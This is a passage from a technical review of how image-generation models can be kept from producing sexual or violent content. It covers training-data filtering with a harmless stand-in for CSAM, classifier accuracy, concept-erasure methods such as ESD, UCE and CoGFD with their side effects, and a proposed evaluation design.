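Testing with real CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so the team used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. The filter removed pictures of children but left pictures of adults wearing glasses. The team trained models with Stable Diffusion's design on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets, CC3M (2.3 million pictures) and LAION-Face (34.3 million). People then judged the generated pictures.

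#### More than 20 detectors

The team compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. Some estimated age from faces or bodies, some asked a vision-language model whether the picture showed a child, and others searched the captions using lists of up to 556 words or a language model. The test sets were 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M and 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, labelled by hand. The table shows the highest-recall detector of each kind. The false-alarm rate is the share of pictures without a child that the detector flagged.

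| What the detector used | Recall, CC3M | False alarms, CC3M | Recall, LAION-Face | False alarms, LAION-Face |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Using captions alone missed a third or more of the children, but adding captions to the image detectors helped find some that the detectors had missed. On CC3M, this raised recall by six points and tripled the false alarms.

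A recall of 94% sounds high, but it leaves a very large number of pictures in a web-scale dataset:

pictures missed = size of dataset × share showing a child × (1 − recall)

About 7% of CC3M's pictures show a child. If the same is true of LAION-2B-en's 2.3 billion pairs, the best detector, with a miss rate of 6.1%, would miss nearly 10 million pictures of children (2.3 billion × 0.07 × 0.061).

The better detectors also need a lot of computing time. Creţu and colleagues estimate that running the best detector for each dataset over LAION-2B-en, one picture at a time, would take between 10 and 476 years. Using many computers in parallel would shorten this but would be expensive. For LAION-Face, the team settled for a faster detector with a recall of 87.3%, which still took nine days on eight high-end processors.

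The chosen filter removed 27% of each dataset. Only about 7% of the pictures in CC3M show a child, so roughly three quarters of the pictures removed from it must have been false alarms. An estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face.

Models trained on the filtered data could still produce a child wearing glasses. The filter missed so many pictures that this result does not show how much the models learned from those pictures and how much they composed from pictures of adults.

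Removing a much broader category has worked better. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Nichol and colleagues trained a model on data filtered to remove people, and then could not get it to produce a person. A filter that broad leaves the model few related pictures to learn from, but a model that can't draw people is of little use to most customers.

#### Women, mothers and playgrounds

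The team also checked whether the filter had damaged anything else. Standard measures of picture quality changed significantly in only two of the comparisons, but such averages can hide changes to particular subjects. So the team had people judge 50 pictures each of a woman, a mother and a playground from each model.

| Subject | Could the filtered models still produce it? | Did its appearance change? |
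|---|---|---|
| Woman | As easily as before | More paintings and other stylised pictures with LAION-Face |
| Mother | As easily, or more so | Looked older with both datasets; more stylised with LAION-Face |
| Playground | Less easily with LAION-Face, no change with CC3M | Not reported |

The filter probably removed most of the playgrounds in LAION-Face, which plausibly explains the playground result. LAION-Face contains only pictures with a human face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's. More than half of CC3M's pictures show no people, which left enough empty playgrounds to learn from. Mothers probably looked older because young mothers more often appear with a child. OpenAI's filters had a similar side effect, removing more pictures of women than of men.

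Creţu and colleagues then tried filters with fewer false alarms. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more stylised. But on CC3M, the new filter made playgrounds harder to produce and mothers more stylised, neither of which had happened before. With so many comparisons, some of these differences could be due to chance. It is more certain that removing one subject also removes whatever usually appears with it. A larger dataset would leave more images of playgrounds, but it would not correct the imbalance caused by a filter that removes young mothers more often than older ones.

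### Which part of sexual violence is easier to find

"Sexual" and "violent" both have disputed boundaries, while "under 18" is clearly defined. For a developer who wants to prevent a model from generating images of sexual violence between adults, the choice of which to filter depends in practice on which one classifiers detect more reliably.

*UnsafeBench* (2024) compared eight classifiers on about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures using the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged pictures that belong in the category. A perfect classifier scores 1. On real pictures, GPT-4V, a large OpenAI model, scored highest for both sexual content (0.87) and violence (0.77). At the study's prices, running it over LAION-2B-en would have cost about $46 million. Among the smaller classifiers that developers can afford to run on billions of pictures, the best scores were 0.83 for sexual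 content and 0.69 for violence.

These scores are probably higher than either kind of classifier would get on the web at large, because the team searched for pictures using unsafe keywords and so collected a much higher share of unsafe ones. The labels were also uncertain, since the human labellers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 across all 11 categories. They gave each unsafe picture only one category, the main one it violated, so the scores don't measure how well any classifier finds violence in a sexual picture.

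*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) found the reverse order when it tested a model on sets of pictures that are harmless separately but harmful together. The model did better on violent conflict than on sexual content or gore. The researchers' explanation is that weapons and confrontations are concrete things to look for, while the boundaries of sexual content and gore are less clear. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they define violence differently and set different tasks.

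For sexual violence, filtering the sexual content is probably better than filtering the violence, because violence classifiers tend to miss the kinds of aggression most common in pornography. A sexual content filter can remove those pictures without recognising the violence, but it could miss an assault that shows little nudity.

### What each filter would remove

A broad sexual filter would remove more than pornography. It could remove pictures of breast examinations, childbirth and anatomy, sex education material, and much of the history of painting and sculpture. A broad violence filter would remove war photography and other news pictures, pictures of surgery and wounds, and many religious and historical paintings.

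Filters on chat models suggest how this works in practice. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) showed AI models pictures from standard collections that psychologists use to study emotion. GPT-4.1 refused only nudity and explicit sexual scenes. Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused severe injuries, accident victims and predators with their prey. These filters act when someone uses the model, but a training filter with the same rules would remove the same pictures. A developer could keep some of them by exempting trusted sources, such as medical collections and museum archives, though the exempted pictures might also help a model learn what the filter was meant to keep out.

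*Safe Latent Diffusion* gives another reason not to remove all unsafe material. Its method steers a model away from unwanted content while it generates a picture, so the model must know what that content looks like. The study's figures show no sign that filtering weakened the method for sexual content. At the method's strongest setting, 6% of pictures from sexual prompts were still flagged in version 1.4, and 5% in the filtered version 2.0. However, version 2.0 could still produce plenty of nudity, so these figures are little evidence of how the method would work on a model that had never seen any.

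### How far the glasses test applies

Glasses are a separate object that looks much the same on a child as on an adult, and the training data contains many adults wearing them. Sexual violence usually involves one person doing something to another, so it might be harder for a model to compose than a child with glasses. Creţu and colleagues similarly caution that CSAM is more complex than their substitute for it.

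Whether a picture shows a child is independent of whether it shows glasses, but in pornography the same act can be both sexual and violent, which also makes filtering harder. A developer who removed only violence would have to decide which sexual acts count as violent, and the dispute over consent shows that reasonable definitions can differ widely. Even if a filter removed every assault, a model could still learn something about force or injury from the many pictures of boxing and wrestling, horror films and medical photographs.

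The standard of success also differs. Creţu and colleagues asked whether a determined person could still obtain the combination, because even one CSAM image is a serious harm. A developer may only want to stop a model from adding violence to sexual pictures when nobody asked for it. An imperfect filter could be much more useful for that, as the large drop in nudity from neutral prompts suggests. But a test would have to count unrequested violence, which neither the glasses study nor the comparisons of Stable Diffusion did.

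## Erasing nudity or violence from a trained model

Filtering helps only if a developer then trains a model on the filtered data, which is slow and expensive. Concept erasure changes a model that already exists, usually within minutes or hours. The two best-known methods, ESD and UCE, date from 2023. Researchers have since improved on both, but still routinely compare new methods against them.

### Fine-tuning a model away from a concept

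*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). The method needs only the name of a concept, such as "nudity", and no pictures, because what the model has already learned about the concept guides the training.

The method uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training can change. At each step, the changeable copy produces a partly finished picture for the concept's name. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions represents what the name adds to the picture. ESD subtracts that difference from the prediction without a prompt:

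target = ε(no prompt) − η × [ε(concept) − ε(no prompt)]

Here ε is the frozen copy's noise prediction and η sets the strength of the erasure. Training adjusts the changeable copy until its prediction for the concept's name matches the target. A positive η makes the model steer away from the concept, whereas with η at zero it would learn only to ignore the word. The team trained each model for 1,000 steps, with one picture per step.

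ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the words of the prompt influence the picture. It suits an artist's name, which affects the picture only when someone types it. ESD-u changes the other layers, which can contribute to a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the team used it for nudity.

On the 4,703 prompts from *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts. ESD-u reduced this to 134, a drop of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on filtered data, produced 417.

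Stronger erasure did more damage to unrelated subjects. The team measured this by having a classifier identify everyday objects in the edited models' pictures.

| Strength (η) | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on everyday objects |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from the weakest setting to the strongest removed about half of the remaining nudity, at nearly five times the cost to other subjects.

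### Rewriting the layers that connect words to images

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaced the training with a calculation. In each cross-attention layer, two matrices transform the numbers that represent a word. One result determines where the word affects the picture, and the other determines what it contributes there. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes both matrices so that "nudity" gives nearly the same results as an empty prompt.

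For each matrix, UCE finds the new version W that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖²

W_old is the original matrix, c stands for an erased word, c* for its replacement (here the empty prompt) and p for a word the developer wants to protect. The first sum pulls each erased word toward its replacement. The second keeps the results for protected words as they were. The problem has an exact solution, so the edit takes less than a minute:

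W = (Σ W_old c* cᵀ + Σ W_old p pᵀ) (Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

*Empty SPACE* (2026) gives the objective with a third term, which penalises any change to the matrix and ensures that the inverse exists.

The formula also shows how erasing one word can affect others. If a developer erases "nudity", protects no other words and sets a small penalty, the result for any other word shifts in proportion to how much its numbers overlap with those for "nudity". For example, if the overlap with "woman" were 0.6 (an invented figure) on a scale where identical words score 1, the result for "woman" would shift 60% as far as the result for "nudity", and in the same direction. Protecting "woman" would prevent nearly all of that shift, but other related words could still change.

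UCE reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u in the same test. But UCE changed the original model's pictures less, with a perceptual difference of 0.12, compared with 0.23 for ESD-u. The 64% is well below the 83% reported in the ESD study, although both studies used the same prompts and nudity detector. Different settings or counting methods may explain the gap, so small differences between published figures mean little.

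### What has replaced ESD and UCE

Newer methods try to erase more concepts at once or to work on newer kinds of model. MACE (2024) can erase up to 100 concepts together by training a small add-on for each and then merging the add-ons. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that MACE takes a lot of computation and doesn't work on autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. *Obliviate* (2026) adapts ESD's approach to such models. Stronger erasure again reduces picture quality, severely in one of the models tested.

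*FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as a reward to maximise in flow-matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. *Empty SPACE* turns UCE's calculation into a series of smaller updates that leave many of the matrix's entries at zero. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) is one of the methods that act during image generation and leave the model unchanged.

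The ESD study said that users could not get around its erasure even with access to the model's weights, but later research has found that erased concepts can often be recovered.

### The 2025 assessment

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ten erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They count 13 methods because they list three strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion and two versions of ESD separately. They treated nudity, violence and horror as separate themes.

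The 5,637 prompts came from four sets: the 4,703 used in the ESD study, 500 sentences from the message board 4chan, 404 prompts from a site that hosts generated pictures, and 30 made from a template. The original model produced 8,015 pictures from them, and three people checked each picture for all three themes. The 4chan prompts were the most offensive, all of them highly toxic, but only 23% of their pictures were unsafe, compared with 76% for the template prompts.

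The main measure is the Erasure Proportion:

Erasure Proportion = (pictures showing the theme before − pictures showing it after) / pictures showing it before

If a model made 200 violent pictures from 1,000 prompts before erasure and 50 afterwards, the Erasure Proportion would be 75%, the relative reduction in violent pictures. The share of pictures that were violent would have fallen from 20% to 5%. The Erasure Proportion is negative if the edited model makes more such pictures than the original. It rises if the edit damages the model so badly that its pictures no longer show anything recognisable, so it needs to be read alongside measures of picture quality.

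To count the pictures, the team used a model that answers questions about images, asking it whether each picture showed any of a theme's keywords. Many of the erasure methods targeted the same keywords.

| Theme | Longer keyword list | Shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | nudity, sex, seductive, genitalia | nudity |
| Violence | violence, fight, corpse, weapons, blood | violence, blood |

Using the same words for erasure and for scoring probably makes the methods look more effective than they are, because the classifier may miss violence that the keywords don't cover. The published percentages imply that the classifier found 347 violent pictures among the original model's output for the 4,703 prompts, while the human raters found 477. For nudity, the classifier found 986 pictures and the raters found 730.

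The violence list also leaves out the acts that make up most aggression in pornography, so a large reduction in "violence" on this test is weak evidence that a method would remove aggression from sexual pictures.

#### Does erasing one theme affect the other?

For models edited to remove a single theme, Chen and colleagues report the reduction in that theme only, so their assessment does not test whether the edit also affects the other theme. If erasing nudity clothed the people in a picture of sexual violence, it would count as a success for nudity whether or not the violence remained. Running the violence question on the existing pictures from the nudity-erased models would show which happened. The nudity question could also be run on the existing pictures from the violence-erased models.

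The human labels could also show how often the original model combined nudity and violence, but the published totals give only an upper limit. The raters found nudity in 16.0% of the pictures, violence in 11.0% and horror in 21.5%. Those shares add up to 48.5%, but only 42.3% of the pictures had any of the three labels, so some had more than one. At most about 500 pictures could have shown both nudity and violence, compared with about 141 if the two were independent. The real number could be above or below 141, since much of the overlap may be between violence and horror.

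### How far erasing one word reaches

The team chose the shorter lists by testing whether suppressing one keyword also suppressed others in the same theme. The tests used negative prompting, which steers the model away from a named subject at each step of generation. The table gives the Erasure Proportion for each pair of words in the violence theme.

| Subject of the pictures | Erase "violence" | Erase "fight" | Erase "corpse" | Erase "weapons" | Erase "blood" |
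|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violence | 100% | 60% | 20% | 13% | 33% |
| Fight | 74% | 42% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Corpse | 89% | 68% | 95% | 63% | 74% |
| Weapons | 70% | 40% | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Blood | 39% | 6% | 22% | 17% | 56% |

Erasing the general word "violence" had the broadest effect, reducing pictures of the other four subjects by an average of 68%. Erasing narrower words mostly had narrower effects. For example, erasing "weapons" removed every picture of weapons but had no effect on pictures of fights. Erasing "violence" worked least well on blood, so the shorter list includes both "violence" and "blood".

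Erasing "nudity" had a slightly wider effect within its own theme. It removed all the pictures for "seductive", 80% for "sex" and 60% for "genitalia". Erasing "sex" removed only 55% of the pictures about sex, so naming a subject directly was not always the best way to remove it.

These figures are rough because the percentages imply only about 15 to 20 pictures for most words. The 39% for blood is probably 7 out of 18, which gives a 95% interval of about 20% to 61%. Negative prompting also leaves the model unchanged, so a word's reach could be different with ESD or UCE.

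### Nudity compared with violence

The next table compares how much each method reduced the two themes on the 4,703 prompts. MACE learned from 200 pictures per theme, and the other methods used the longer keyword lists. AdvUnlearn, a 2024 method, trains against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back.

| Method | Reduction in nudity | Reduction in violence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Negative prompting | 83% | 95% |
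| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 97% | 99% |
| ESD-u | 64% | 18% |
| ESD-x | 42% | 40% |
| UCE | 65% | 65% |
| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 94% |
| MACE | 65% | 57% |

Eight of the 13 configurations reduced violence more than nudity, although the difference for UCE was less than a percentage point, so violence was not generally harder to erase. ESD-u was the clearest exception. On the 4chan prompts, the model edited with ESD-u produced more violent pictures than the original, 95 compared with 82, according to counts calculated from the percentages.

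Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning methods depend heavily on settings chosen for each concept. They used each method's recommended general settings, so ESD-u's result may be weak partly because it wasn't tuned for violence. The violence percentages are also less certain because the number of pictures counted as violent was less than half the number counted as nude.

Some methods were less effective when they had to erase nudity, violence and horror all at once. ESD-u reduced unsafe pictures across the four prompt sets by only 5%, and UCE by 26%, when the target was all 14 keywords for these concepts. AdvUnlearn reduced them by 71%, but training it for a single concept took about ten hours. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced them by 92%. The method needs no training, but anyone running the model can switch it off.

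### Damage to nearby concepts

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), Saha, Saha and colleagues measured what else changes when a method erases an everyday object. They combined each of 79 objects with different sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts. They tested six methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE, and made four pictures per prompt with each edited model.

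Before editing, the model drew the requested object about 92% of the time. After erasure, it still drew erased objects 23–34% of the time, and it drew the objects it was supposed to keep only 53–67% of the time, with the UCE method scoring highest. Erasure did more damage to objects that were more similar to the erased one. For example, after erasing "blue couch", the edited models could no longer draw a blue chair.

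Erasing a broad category often failed to erase the specific kinds within it. In seven of the eleven categories, including vehicles and food, models treated with any of the methods still produced the category more than 80% of the time when the prompt named a particular kind. "Violence" is a broad category too, so a developer would need to check specific kinds of violence as well as the general word. Negative prompting affected more of the violence theme than these results would suggest, but the two studies used different methods and subjects.

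Erasing an object also made models more likely to apply its description to other objects in the same prompt. When a prompt gave one object a property such as "wooden", the original model wrongly applied it to a second object about 35% of the time. After the first object was erased from the model, the rate rose to 52–61%. In one example, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird and no bench.

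Saha and colleagues found that erasing many versions of an object one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. This approach might help with a theme like violence, which covers several subjects. But the UCE study found that ESD tended to damage the model more when it erased artists' styles one at a time, so the extra erasure may also do more damage.

#### Varied descriptions

A single keyword captures only part of a concept and may overlap with things the developer wants to keep. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "man" and "woman", which share features such as faces and bodies, so erasing one makes the model worse at drawing the other.

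Their method describes the concept in many ordinary situations. For a named person, it might pair "this person waving" with "a man waving" and train the model to treat the first as the second. Because waving appears in both phrases, the model is less likely to forget it. Whole sentences caused too much forgetting in methods that edit cross-attention directly, so for those the team varies only the part that names the target. They report better erasure and less damage across several kinds of concept, including nudity.

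*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combines varied descriptions with reference pictures. A language model writes the descriptions, and software blends them in random proportions during training. The training target is the same as ESD's. The paper also tests how erasing "gun" affects three harmless objects.

| Model | Camera | Phone | Umbrella |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 93% | 98% | 96% |
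| ESD | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| UCE | 87% | 94% | 94% |
| Co-Erasing, an earlier method using text and pictures | 40% | 53% | 56% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 92% | 96% | 96% |

The percentages show how well each model could still produce the object. Each appears to be based on only about 50 to 70 pictures, so UCE's small losses could be due to chance. The losses for cameras under ESD and Co-Erasing are much too large to be explained that way. Using reference pictures can increase the losses if the model learns to avoid a shape or pose along with the gun.

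#### Protecting related concepts

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, let a developer list related concepts to keep. Their method, CARE, works during generation and subtracts the erased concept from what each word contributes to the picture. To decide what to subtract, it first reduces the parts that the erased concept shares with the protected ones:

d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

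Here t represents the erased concept, the rows of B represent the M protected concepts, and d is the direction that CARE removes. A small γ protects those M concepts more, and a large γ brings the method close to removing t itself.

When the team erased the cartoon dog Snoopy, pictures of Mickey Mouse and other characters changed less than with the previous best method. But when it erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey was harder to remove than with that earlier method. The team tested characters, artists' styles and celebrities, but not nudity or violence.

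### Pictures of women, news, medicine and sport

Erasing nudity could easily alter ordinary pictures of women, but the studies above don't measure this directly. Saha and colleagues left people out of their test, and Chen and colleagues did not compare pictures of women with pictures of men. There is reason to expect an effect, because Wolfe and colleagues found that CLIP matches photographs of women with sexual phrases more readily than it does photographs of men. If the numbers that represent "woman" also overlap more with those for "nudity" than the numbers for "man" do, an edit like UCE's would change pictures of women more than pictures of men unless the developer protected the word "woman".

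Chen and colleagues checked which body parts each nudity-erasing method removed, comparing breasts, genitals and buttocks with parts such as feet, armpits and bellies. ESD-u reduced both groups almost equally, within 0.3 percentage points. SalUn, which learns from unsafe pictures, reduced the harmless parts by 6 points more than the sexual ones. The most selective method reduced the sexual parts by only 12 points more than the harmless ones. Erasing nudity may therefore cover people up more generally, which could affect pictures of swimmers, dancers or patients.

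Erasing violence by keyword could impair a model's ability to depict legitimate subjects. "Fight" could include boxing and wrestling, "blood" could include surgery, and "weapons" and "corpse" could include much war reporting. Erasing "gun" damaged images of cameras, which shows that erasure can affect harmless objects, but this result doesn't show what happens to a whole news scene.

The broadest evidence comes from 10,000 captions of everyday photographs. With the longer keyword lists, all nine configurations that work from text alone produced images that matched these captions less well after erasing violence than after erasing nudity. The CLIP-based score for UCE was 26.0 after erasing nudity and 25.6 after erasing violence, while AdvUnlearn's dropped from 24.1 to 20.6. This may be because violence overlaps with more of ordinary life, including sport, or because the violence list had five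 words and the nudity list had four. The scores are averages over all captions, so we can't tell from them which subjects changed.

A direct test would give the original and edited models the same ordinary prompts and the same random starting noise. For nudity, the prompts would describe women and men in everyday clothes, and human raters would judge whether the subjects' age, body or clothing had changed. For violence, the prompts would describe sports matches, surgical operations and news events without mentioning injury. If images of boxing or surgery got worse, a developer could add that subject to the protected concepts, though the Mickey Mouse result suggests that this might also preserve some of the violence.

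## Erasing a combination while keeping its parts

If a developer erases violence to prevent images of sexual violence, the model can also no longer produce battle scenes or boxing matches. Combination erasure instead aims to stop the model from producing two things together while still letting it produce each one alone. Of the ways to change a trained model, this comes closest to removing an association. Researchers have tried it on pairs such as children and alcohol, but no published test appears to have paired sexual content with violence.

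### The problem and the CoGFD method

*Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the problem. A combination is a set of concepts that appear in one image, such as a child, drinking and wine. A theme, such as underage drinking, is a label that many different combinations can fit. The goal is to make the model much less likely to produce images of the theme while leaving it almost as good at everything else.

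Erasing a combination of concepts while keeping its parts is harder than erasing one concept, for two reasons. First, a model that no longer draws kids drinking wine may still draw boys drinking beer. Second, training a model away from a phrase tends to make it worse at handling every word in the phrase, including harmless ones like "kids".

The CoGFD method deals with the variety of combinations by having GPT-4 build a graph of them. One copy of GPT-4 takes a combination, splits it into its parts, and lists phrases that mean the same thing or describe a more specific case. Another copy checks the list, and in one example it corrected "youth drinks beverage", which would have covered lemonade, to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". CoGFD then picks a new combination from the graph and repeats the process. A graph for sexual violence would need the same care, because someone would have to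 decide whether to include consensual rough sex.

To protect the parts, CoGFD relies on the order in which a diffusion model works. The main shapes and layout of a picture form in the early steps and the details come later, so CoGFD compares the edited model with the original in the early steps only:

D(p) = Σ ‖ε_edited(p) − ε_original(p)‖²

Here ε is a model's noise prediction for the prompt p, and the sum runs over the early steps. Training then minimises this loss:

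loss = α × exp(−D(combination)) + (1 − α) × exp(Σ D(part))

The combination term shrinks as the edited model's prediction for the combination moves away from the original model's. The parts term grows if the predictions for "child" or "wine" alone change. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1, which strongly favours preserving the parts. Erasing the combination can lower the loss by at most 0.1, and a total change of about 0.105 in the predictions for the parts would cancel that reduction.

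The team tested each piece of the method by leaving it out. The table gives CLIP scores, which measure how well the pictures match their prompts. The scores should be low for the combination and high for its parts.

| Version | Erased combination | Its parts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| Full CoGFD | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| Without splitting combinations into parts | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Without phrases that mean the same | 27.7 | 28.1 |
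| Without more specific cases | 24.6 | 27.9 |
| Applied to the last quarter of the steps instead of the first | 31.0 | 30.2 |

Without the split into parts, the method still erased the combination but damaged the parts about four times as much. It erased almost nothing when applied to the late steps.

### What CoGFD erased and what it kept

For the main test of erasure, Nie and colleagues wrote 100 combinations for each of ten themes, none of them sexual. Five themes concern minors: drinking, smoking, driving, using weapons and working. The others are drunk driving, weapons in schools, smoking in pregnancy, Muslims with pork, and Muslims with alcohol. The last two show how much the choice of what counts as harmful depends on who writes the list, since many people would see nothing harmful in a picture of a Muslim near a pork dish.

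The team trained on one combination per theme, then had people judge five pictures for each of the other 99. In all ten themes, CoGFD led to fewer inappropriate pictures than any of five older methods, including ESD and UCE. The comparison favours CoGFD, though, because its graph supplied many related combinations, while the older methods had only the one used for training. Giving every method the full graph would show how much of CoGFD's advantage comes from its loss function.

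The preservation test used 100 pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in the sketch style. The team trained each model until a classifier found neither the object nor the style in its pictures of the erased pair. The team then prompted each model for the same object in other styles and for other objects in the same style.

| Method | Object still recognised in other styles | Style still recognised with other objects |
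|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| Concept Ablation | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

Only CoGFD kept both parts above 90%. SalUn seems to have removed the combination mostly by erasing the style, and Forget-Me-Not by erasing the object. Protecting the two parts might have raised UCE's scores, but Nie and colleagues don't report whether they did this.

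An object and a style are also easier to separate than sex and violence, because a single act can be both.

### Other ways to erase a combination

*Moderator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, lets a developer write a rule for a specific context, such as a named actor advertising a fast-food chain. The system has the original model generate the forbidden pictures, trains a copy of the model on them, and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model. Wang, Li and colleagues scored the forbidden content, related content (the actor alone) and unrelated content separately. They had rules for nudity, pornography, blood and violence, but none for any two of these combined.

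*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, TRuST, with CoGFD. TRuST looks for the weights that most affect how well a picture matches the target phrase, changes only those, and repeats the search after every training step. It needed 60 steps, compared with 150 for CoGFD, and preserved the individual concepts better by the team's CLIP scores.

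TRuST can erase several combinations at once. When it erased one, the CLIP score for the target fell from 31.3 to 19.3, and the score for other prompts was 30.4. When it erased four (a boy holding a gun, a drunk driver, a child drinking alcohol and a pregnant woman drinking alcohol), the scores were 21.1 and 30.7. Mansi and colleagues also tested nudity, but only by itself.

Their test of relations is more relevant to sexual violence. TRuST could stop a model from drawing a cat on a table while still letting it draw a cat under one. A method that only keeps two things from appearing together, regardless of who does what to whom, could block harmless scenes and miss harmful ones. However, the version the team recommends for combinations sometimes removed one of the parts from the picture instead of changing the relation.

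### Erasing one concept from a prompt that names several

*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, October 2026) presents HGSS, a method for erasing a single concept from prompts that also mention other things. Despite the word "compositional" in the title, HGSS does not solve the problem of erasing a combination while keeping its parts. It edits the numbers that represent the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

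HGSS builds on an earlier method, Semantic Surgery, which finds words in the prompt that resemble the erased concept and subtracts their meaning. Semantic Surgery can miss "poodle" when the target is "mammal", and after removing a blue car it may turn the dog beside it blue. HGSS recognizes that a poodle is a mammal by using WordNet, a dictionary that records which things are kinds of other things. It then adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt at three points early in generation to keep each adjective attached to its own noun.

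Dai and colleagues tested HGSS on the 79 everyday objects that Saha and colleagues had used to measure side effects.

| Result | Original model | UCE | Semantic Surgery | HGSS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Erased object still appears | 92.7% | 30.0% | 25.3% | 8.1% |
| Erased category appears through a specific kind | 91.7% | 84.3% | 29.5% | 10.0% |
| Erased object's attributes appear on another object | 35.0% | 52.1% | 82.2% | 38.3% |
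| Related objects still appear when requested | 92.2% | 66.9% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

The gains in erasure are large, but the last row is worrying because HGSS succeeded only 30% of the time at drawing the related objects it was supposed to keep. Dai and colleagues say they chose those objects differently for Semantic Surgery and HGSS, so the figure is not directly comparable with UCE's, but it is still no evidence that HGSS spares neighbouring concepts. On a separate benchmark of objects and styles, HGSS erased objects more often than Semantic Surgery (94.3% against 90.2%) but was worse at drawing the other objects (94.6% against 98.3%).

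In images generated from the 4,703 prompts from *Safe Latent Diffusion*, a nudity detector found 25 exposed body parts with HGSS, compared with 46 for Semantic Surgery, 165 for UCE and 751 for the original model. Dai and colleagues treat this as a check on ordinary erasure, not on erasing combinations. They did not test violence, and their results tables do not include CoGFD.

HGSS set to target violence would remove it from a prompt for sexual violence, but also from a prompt for a battle. Because HGSS leaves the model's weights unchanged, a developer could switch it on only for prompts that mention both sex and violence. That would approximate erasing only the combination, provided the software detected those prompts.

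### Requested combinations and unrequested additions

All these methods start from a prompt that names the unwanted content, but an association can also show up when a prompt names only one of the two things. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) gives a harmless example in which a request for a duck almost always produces water as well. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) reports that one prompt about an oil painting produced nudity about 13% of the time, although the prompt did not ask for it.

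CoGFD could leave such additions in place. Its loss penalises any change from what the original model draws for each part alone. If the original model adds violence to 10% of the pictures it makes from purely sexual prompts, training would tend to preserve that rate. The edited model could then omit the combination whenever a prompt describes it, but still produce it from purely sexual prompts.

Fixing this would require a different training target for the parts. For sexual prompts, for instance, the target could be the original model's prediction steered away from violence, much as ESD steers away from an erased concept. Nobody seems to have tried this for a pair of concepts. By contrast, weighting the training data to make sex and violence independent mainly targets cases where the model adds one when the user asked only for the other.

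### An evaluation that would measure both

Measuring both effects requires four groups of prompts, all with adult subjects only: neither sexual nor violent, sexual only, violent only, and both. The original and edited models would receive the same prompts and the same starting noise. Two people would label each picture, one for sexual content and the other for violence, without seeing the prompt or each other's label.

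The table shows how four models might score. The numbers are invented, and each is a percentage of the pictures made from that group of prompts.

| Model | Prompts for both: sexual and violent | Sexual prompts: sexual | Sexual prompts: sexual and violent | Violent prompts: violent | Violent prompts: sexual and violent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 50 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 6 |
| Blocks requests only | 5 | 78 | 10 | 78 | 6 |
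| Stops additions only | 48 | 78 | 2 | 78 | 1 |
| Damaged by the edit | 5 | 25 | 3 | 30 | 2 |

A test that used only prompts for both sex and violence would give the same score to the model that blocks requests and the one that is damaged. The damaged model adds violence to 3% of its pictures from sexual prompts, compared with 10% for the original, because it makes far fewer sexual pictures. Of the sexual pictures it does make, 12% are violent, almost the same share as in the original (12.5%). The prompts for neither sex nor violence show how often the labels appear when the prompt doesn't call for them.

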